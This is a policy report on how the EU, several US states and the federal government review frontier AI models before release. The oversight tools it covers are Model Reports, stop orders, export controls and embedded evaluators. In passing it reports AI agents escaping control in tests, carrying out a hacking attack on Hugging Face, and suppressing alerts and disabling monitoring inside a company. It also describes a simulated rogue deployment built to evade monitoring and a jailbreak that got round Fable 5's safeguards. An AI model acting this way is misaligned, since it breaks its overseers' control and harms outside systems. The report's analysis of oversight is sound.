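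A company that refuses to sign the Code must still follow the law. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI, but it can propose its own way to meet them and cannot point to the Code as evidence of compliance.

### When the AI Office receives the report

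Before launch, the developer writes a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what could change that judgement and how the developer decided to proceed. The report must also include the test results and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories give the AI Office access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market", so the office may receive it as late as launch day.

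A developer may also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The interim report must include the developer's reasons for accepting the risk and any major changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the test results, the detailed description of safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore have to wait three weeks to check the evidence behind the developer's reasons.

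For example, if Tamarack launched its model on Monday 1 March, the full report could arrive on 22 March. If Tamarack had also published the weights, anyone could have downloaded them by then.

The American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to object before a drug could go on sale. The Code gives the AI Office no waiting period, so a slow regulator cannot delay a useful model. But Frances Kelsey got more time to review thalidomide just by asking questions, and the AI Office cannot do the same in a difficult case.

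The timing is stricter for changes to a model already on sale. If a planned change materially undermines the original safety justification, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Even then, the developer has up to five business days after approving the updated report to send it to the AI Office.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect a year after the developers' duties did. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises these models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems.

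| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer complies with the Act |
| Evaluate a model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Request safeguards | When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate |
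| Order urgent interim measures | When there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Impose a fine | When a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act or fails to comply with a request |

An evaluation can involve much more than reading the Model Report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, but the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in the previous 12 months.

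According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but that provision oddly omits Article 55. To demand better safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must normally evaluate the model first, which could take weeks or longer. The rules do not explicitly require an evaluation before it requests a restriction or recall, although it would presumably need good evidence that such a drastic step was necessary.

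A developer that ignores one of these measures risks a fine, even though the Act calls them requests. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. To fine a developer that broke the Code, the Commission would have to show that the developer had also broken the Act.

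The power to order interim measures is the closest the Commission has to a veto before release. Under the implementing regulation, it can use this power to prevent a developer from putting a model on the market. But the developer can launch unless the Commission issues the order first. A developer might also challenge the order in court, arguing that the provisions under which the Commission adopted the regulation let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but not block a launch.

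Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission began by sending developers formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so Mätzler's date is more likely.

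Model developers had to answer the requests, although the title "Simple request for information" suggests that answering was optional. The European Commission's *Article 91* page states that a developer "shall supply the information requested", and failing to do so is a ground for a fine.

Reports also differ on who received which questions. Arab 48 wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, went to developers the Commission has not named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer the safety questions.

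On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI had to submit a Model Report for any of them.

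The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of reporting by the German outlet Heise. The facilities would let it rely less on developers' own results. By early December it did not appear to have announced a fine, restriction or recall under these powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and companies may have changed their practices in response to its questions. But nobody knows yet whether the Commission would stop a popular model over its developer's objections.

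### Can a developer always pass its own test?

A developer that sets its own criteria could choose ones that its model will meet. For example, Tamarack could raise its misuse limit from 10 to 50 in 1,000 on 26 February, after testers had found a rate of 30 in 1,000.

The Code makes this harder to hide. Tamarack would have to record the change and the reasons for it in its framework, and show in the Model Report that 50 in 1,000 was safe enough with a margin for error. The AI Office would see that Tamarack had raised the limit a week after a bad test result. If the justification was poor, this would be strong evidence that Tamarack had failed to reduce the risk as Article 55 requires.

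But Tamarack could send the AI Office its revised framework as late as 5 March, four days after the model went on sale. The Code requires a developer to approve its framework at least two weeks before launch, but it doesn't clearly apply that minimum to later updates.

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (Samwald et al.) also requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test a model before release, with enough time and access. A developer can skip this if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days can count as such a search. If nobody suitable applies, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty, but it decides how much weight that uncertainty gets.

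The evaluators also measure the risk but do not decide whether it is acceptable. If they confirmed Tamarack's figure of 30 in 1,000, the company could still launch under its new limit. It would only have to report whether and how their findings influenced the decision. Outside testing therefore makes it difficult for a developer to misstate the results but does little to stop it from setting a lenient standard.

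A developer can pass its own test at launch and later fail the Commission's. The threat of a fine or recall gives it a reason to choose criteria it can defend. That threat works best for hosted models, which the developer can still withdraw, and worst for published weights.

Requiring signatories to submit the full Model Report 20 business days before launch would close much of the gap. Developers would still decide whether to release the model, but the AI Office could read the evidence and order interim measures first.

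## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois also let developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Their laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and California can penalise developers that break their own frameworks. Legislators in California and New York first passed stricter bills that would have banned some releases. California's governor vetoed one, and New York dropped the ban from the other before it took effect.

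### The bans that did not survive

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in August 2024. The bill applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and mass casualties from a biological weapon. The ban also covered any use beyond training, testing and legal compliance, so it would have applied as soon as staff began using a model for ordinary work.

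New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon or crime of a specified kind.

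Both bans set a binding limit on the risk a released model could pose, but neither required the developer to get approval before launch. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state's attorney general could have sued after the launch. SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit and a signed statement of compliance, but the developer could have submitted the statement up to 30 days after launch. Neither bill set a numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk, so a court would have had to decide what the term meant, much as courts do in negligence cases.

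The penalties were large enough to influence a release decision. Suppose the imaginary developer Tamarack, which would lose $20 million in sales by waiting four weeks, had spent $300 million on computing power to train its model. SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10% of that cost, or $30 million, for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. New York's bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under either bill, the attorney general could also seek an injunction, whose effect a developer could not offset with revenue from the launch.

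Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller models could also be dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to a newer California law, SB 53. The final act drops the bill's original ban and instead requires developers to publish a safety framework, report on each model and disclose incidents.

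### How SB 53 works

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind it. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better laws later. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the disclosures.

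The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out these duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

1. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This has to describe its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and how it reviews all this when it decides whether to release a model.
2. Before or at the moment of release, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
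3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.
4. It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it has followed its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

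The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 makes a company's policy a legal duty by requiring the developer to "comply with" its own framework. If Tamarack's framework says that a panel must approve every launch, launching without that approval breaks the law. But SB 53 doesn't require Tamarack to have a panel, set a limit on successful misuse or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

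SB 53 is also easier to avoid than the vetoed bill. Under SB 53, a developer does not "deploy" a model when only its staff use it, or when it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Tamarack could therefore argue that its preview for 200,000 "testers" needed no report.

### Faster reports in New York, audits in Illinois

New York's final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state by then and that a new state office will oversee them. The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services and can write rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could use those rules to make vague duties more precise without new legislation.

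| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Main test for who is covered | Training cost above $100 million | Total training costs above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
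| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but from 2028 large developers must also have independent audits of their compliance. This is unusual, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement, which met fierce opposition. Developers in California only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

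In New York, a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help the state office review the frameworks that developers submit. The centre could identify a weak framework, whereas an Illinois auditor who checks only compliance might report that the developer had fully complied with it.

New York's final act uses California's narrow definition of an incident, which reduces the advantage of its shorter deadline. In both states, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone is hurt. An analysis for the California State Assembly confirms that amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Even if no one is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke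 such behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody and is not known to have done close to $1 billion of damage. Under the narrower definition, OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the exception for deception. Whether it met the exception is arguable, since the agents were taking a test of hacking rather than of deception.

Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, a developer also had to report a model that acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test. If they had known enough by then to recognise an incident of this kind, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. Officials might still not have understood the report or acted on it.

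### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with High cybersecurity abilities. Within days, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. It argued that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for a model at this level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

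OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had High cyber abilities and could also work on its own for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work on its own for that long.

OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule from the start, and it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model. But the framework did not clearly state the condition, so its readers could not have known about it. If a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day, the rule restrains it only where the wording is unambiguous. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons.

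The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it appears to have taken no public enforcement action over the release. The Midas Project could not take the matter to court, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The law's first serious test therefore ended without an official answer on what "comply with" means when a framework is unclear.

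### Do penalties encourage weaker policies?

A developer that can be fined for breaking its framework can reduce that risk by following the framework more carefully or by promising less in it. If Tamarack's framework limits successful misuse to 10 attempts in 1,000, releasing a model that allows 30 is plainly a violation. If the framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general has to prove that Tamarack's were not appropriate, which is much harder.

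Tamarack could also keep a numerical limit in its framework and raise it just before launch. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. If Tamarack raised its limit to 50 in 1,000 on 26 February and launched on 1 March, the public might not see the change until 28 March. A poor justification would embarrass Tamarack, but SB 53 does not require the state to accept it before the launch.

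OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this concern but does not prove it. The February complaint was about the *Preparedness Framework*, which promises to halt development of Critical models. In May, OpenAI left that promise out of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain argues that the omission casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the promise. The newer document had other purposes too, but a company's lawyers would normally advise it to keep its most demanding promises out of the document that regulators can enforce.

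The ban on misleading statements closes part of this gap because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If OpenAI publicly promised to halt development without intending to, it could be liable even though the promise is not in its legal framework. It would be much harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise it had made sincerely.

SB 1047 dealt with the problem more directly. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with those of developers with similar models. Writing a weak protocol would have increased Tamarack's legal risk. The comparison would have worked less well if every developer had weakened its protocol at once, since each could have pointed to the others.

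Penalizing developers for breaking their own policies probably makes those policies vaguer. This need not make the models less safe, because a developer can apply stricter rules internally than it publishes, and customers and employees may still object to a weak policy. But vague policies make it harder for outsiders to tell when a developer has lowered its standards. Removing the penalties would not solve this, since developers could then break precise promises without legal consequences. A better solution is a minimum standard set by someone other than the developers.

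### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 unnamed parties the state may identify later. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a large number of people.

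Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53 or the agreements that allowed OpenAI's restructuring. SB 53 could still come up, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and plaintiffs can use it to argue that a defendant broke some other law. The older laws have an advantage for the state because they cover careless testing even if no release, death or billion-dollar loss follows.

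The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. International Business Times UK reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's count of more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests. If the court counted each occasion as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties for 80 occasions would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be about $85 million.

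The other remedies could affect OpenAI more. The state is asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. A judge could, for example, forbid OpenAI to run certain tests unless its monitors were on, a restriction on development that OpenAI's executives could not override or rewrite.

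OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers' models have broken into outside systems, but this does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Bonta's office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

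The complaint also cites OpenAI's report, from early October, that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This is close to the kind of deception that SB 53 requires developers to report. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

No court had ruled on the claims by the end of November. The state sued four months after the attack, and the case could take years. A lawsuit can change how OpenAI tests its next models, but it is too slow to stop a dangerous test already running.

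### Verifiers that developers do not choose

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of qualified outside reviewers. SB 813 sets up a system for approving "independent verification organisations", which can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027.

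The two laws do not appear to require a developer to pass an outside review before release. Newsom separately asked state agencies to consider such a requirement. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November and recommends that the state set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, which licensed verifiers would turn into tests. Random Lengths News, which printed the governor's announcement, says developers would have to undergo testing throughout training, development and deployment.

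State standards would solve much of the problem with self-written frameworks, because a developer could no longer reduce its duties by promising less. But they would be hard to write, because a fixed limit that suits this year's models may miss the dangers of next year's. SB 53 left the details to developers for this reason. The state could keep the standards broad and let verifiers update the tests, but the verifiers would then have much of the power to decide what is safe enough.

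Their independence would therefore matter a great deal. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports two proposed remedies. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise, and it might assign evaluations itself instead of letting developers hire the evaluator.

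The second remedy is stronger. Developers would apparently still pay, since the report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees, but a verifier who gave Tamarack bad news would not risk losing its business. The verifiers would also send the state their findings without redactions, so Tamarack could not hide an embarrassing result. It is unclear whether a developer would have to delay releasing a model that failed. If not, the verifier's report would be useful evidence for a lawsuit or a stop order but would not itself block the release.

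### Emergency stop orders

The report's best-known proposal would let state officials halt a model themselves. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate what went wrong.

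SB 1047 also had a "kill switch" provision, which required developers to be able to shut down their models but did not let officials order a shutdown directly. According to CSIS, newer bills in New York, California, Illinois and Michigan left out even this requirement. A stronger version of the idea returned after the attacks in the summer of 2026.

California's proposal would let officials stop a model before a court reviews the decision, whereas Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to persuade a judge first. Suppose officials learn on a Friday night that Tamarack's model is attacking a power grid, and a judge cannot hear the case until Monday. Under the federal draft, the model could keep running over the weekend. Under California's proposal, it would stop on Friday, and Tamarack would bear the losses from the shutdown if the officials were wrong. A quick court review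 and the requirement to use the mildest sufficient measure would limit those losses.

Officials can use this power only if they hear about a danger in time. The report therefore proposes requiring developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, broadening the definition of what they must report, and protecting contractors and former employees who raise concerns. It also proposes letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI, which could restrict development long before a developer plans a release.

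California's stop order, like the one in the federal draft, would let regulators block a model but would not require developers to get approval before releasing it. The order would not apply to copies that people had already downloaded.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Congress could still override state rules.

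## Federal and outside review before release in the United States

Federal agencies test many American frontier models before release, but only because developers let them, and the rules for these tests don't let any agency delay a launch. In June 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, using laws meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

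### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models early.

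The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". From there, the process has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
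3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The release to partners could be weeks earlier, so officials may see a model before any other outsider does. The 30 days are a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply.

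The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order also sets no consequences if the government finds a model dangerous, so the developer could release it without adding safeguards, repeating the tests or waiting. The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

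Another clause leaves intact any powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them.

### Who tests the models

The Commerce Department also has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works under separate agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

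By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Experts from other agencies can take part, some tests can take place in classified settings, and CAISI can test a model again after release.

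A model without safeguards is the right one for measuring dangerous abilities, but testing it cannot show whether the safeguards on the public version work. A release decision usually depends on both the model's abilities and its safeguards.

CAISI's position is also weak. When the May agreements came out, it had no permanent basis in law, and none of the draft bills to give it one had passed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. A developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could take longer to give evaluators its next model.

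### A framework the public has not seen

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it, and it was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

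The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that leaving the framework unclassified did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

The government can reasonably keep the benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But it could publish the procedure, including how long a review takes, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result, without helping anyone cheat. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

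Secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published. A small developer that has not seen the framework can't easily judge whether to join. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that participants may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results, and that collecting these details in government systems could attract hackers.

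### How the Commerce Department halted Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, were now subject to export controls. Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

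The government's order directly caused the suspension. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, and both models were offline worldwide by midnight.

The government said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Both sides may have been right, because a common weakness matters more when the model is unusually dangerous. Testers can also miss this kind of weakness if they work mainly on versions without safeguards.

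On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In his letter lifting them, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with the government on "releases for Mythos, Fable and future models". He wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". For two weeks in June, Anthropic was in effect under the kind of licensing requirement that the president had declined to authorise in his order.

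The White House asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch until 9 July. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but Anthropic's models were under export controls that month, which probably gave the request more weight. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing, adding, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

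### A power with an uncertain legal basis

The government published neither the order against Anthropic nor its legal basis. Just Security and Lawfare, two websites on national security law, concluded that the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. It has regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China.

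Lawfare found this basis "facially plausible". An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more skeptical. A customer who uses a hosted model receives its answers, but the letter targeted the models themselves. The department may have been trying to control potential access to answers that did not yet exist, although its export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release of technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move an "unprecedented use of export control laws". Anthropic complied and the department soon withdrew the controls, so the argument remains largely untested.

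Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The department could therefore take a model away from every user in a few hours, faster than a court or a review panel could have acted.

But export law is poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe, because its restrictions depend on who uses the model. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5, including any who wanted the jailbreak for a crime. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic ran its models on servers it could control, but the same letter would have done little to restrict a model whose weights had been published.

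### The White House Accord

After the summer's hacking incidents, the administration turned to a gentler approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign.

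Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of checks. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and an outside auditor and a board committee provide further review.

The Accord originally left much of the timing open. On 3 December the companies and the government set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

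| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

An auditor could therefore start work a month before a company has finalized the standards for its controls. The company sets these standards itself, so it can make the audit easier by choosing lenient ones. It also hires the auditor, which puts the auditor under the pressure METR described to California's senators to stay on good terms with the company.

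A signatory to the Accord that ignored its auditor and launched a model would break a promise, but that alone would not be illegal. If it falsely claimed to be complying, it might violate a rule against misleading statements, such as California's. The Accord will probably be most useful to companies whose boards have paid little attention to safety, because it gives directors a reason to ask for evidence. It adds less at OpenAI, which already has a board-level committee that can delay a release.

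### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, whereas most outside testers receive a model shortly before launch.

METR has already tried something similar. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was a malicious version of Claude. He had to work out how to run a model without the company's permission (a "rogue deployment") and avoid getting caught. This requires knowing how the company monitors its systems and who has access to them. A tester who could only send questions to a finished model would learn little about either.

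OpenAI's earlier arrangements were more limited. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside groups have used their own methods to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and attempts to escape oversight, among other things.

In November 2026 OpenAI reached agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and METR for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining how models work internally. Together they could check claims that are hard to verify from a model's answers alone, such as whether a model behaves the same way when it doesn't identify the situation as a test.

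Better access does not let an evaluator veto a release. OpenAI has described outside tests as a supplement to its own evaluations under the *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. Unless an agreement changes that rule, an evaluator can stop a release only by persuading the leadership or telling someone else who can act.

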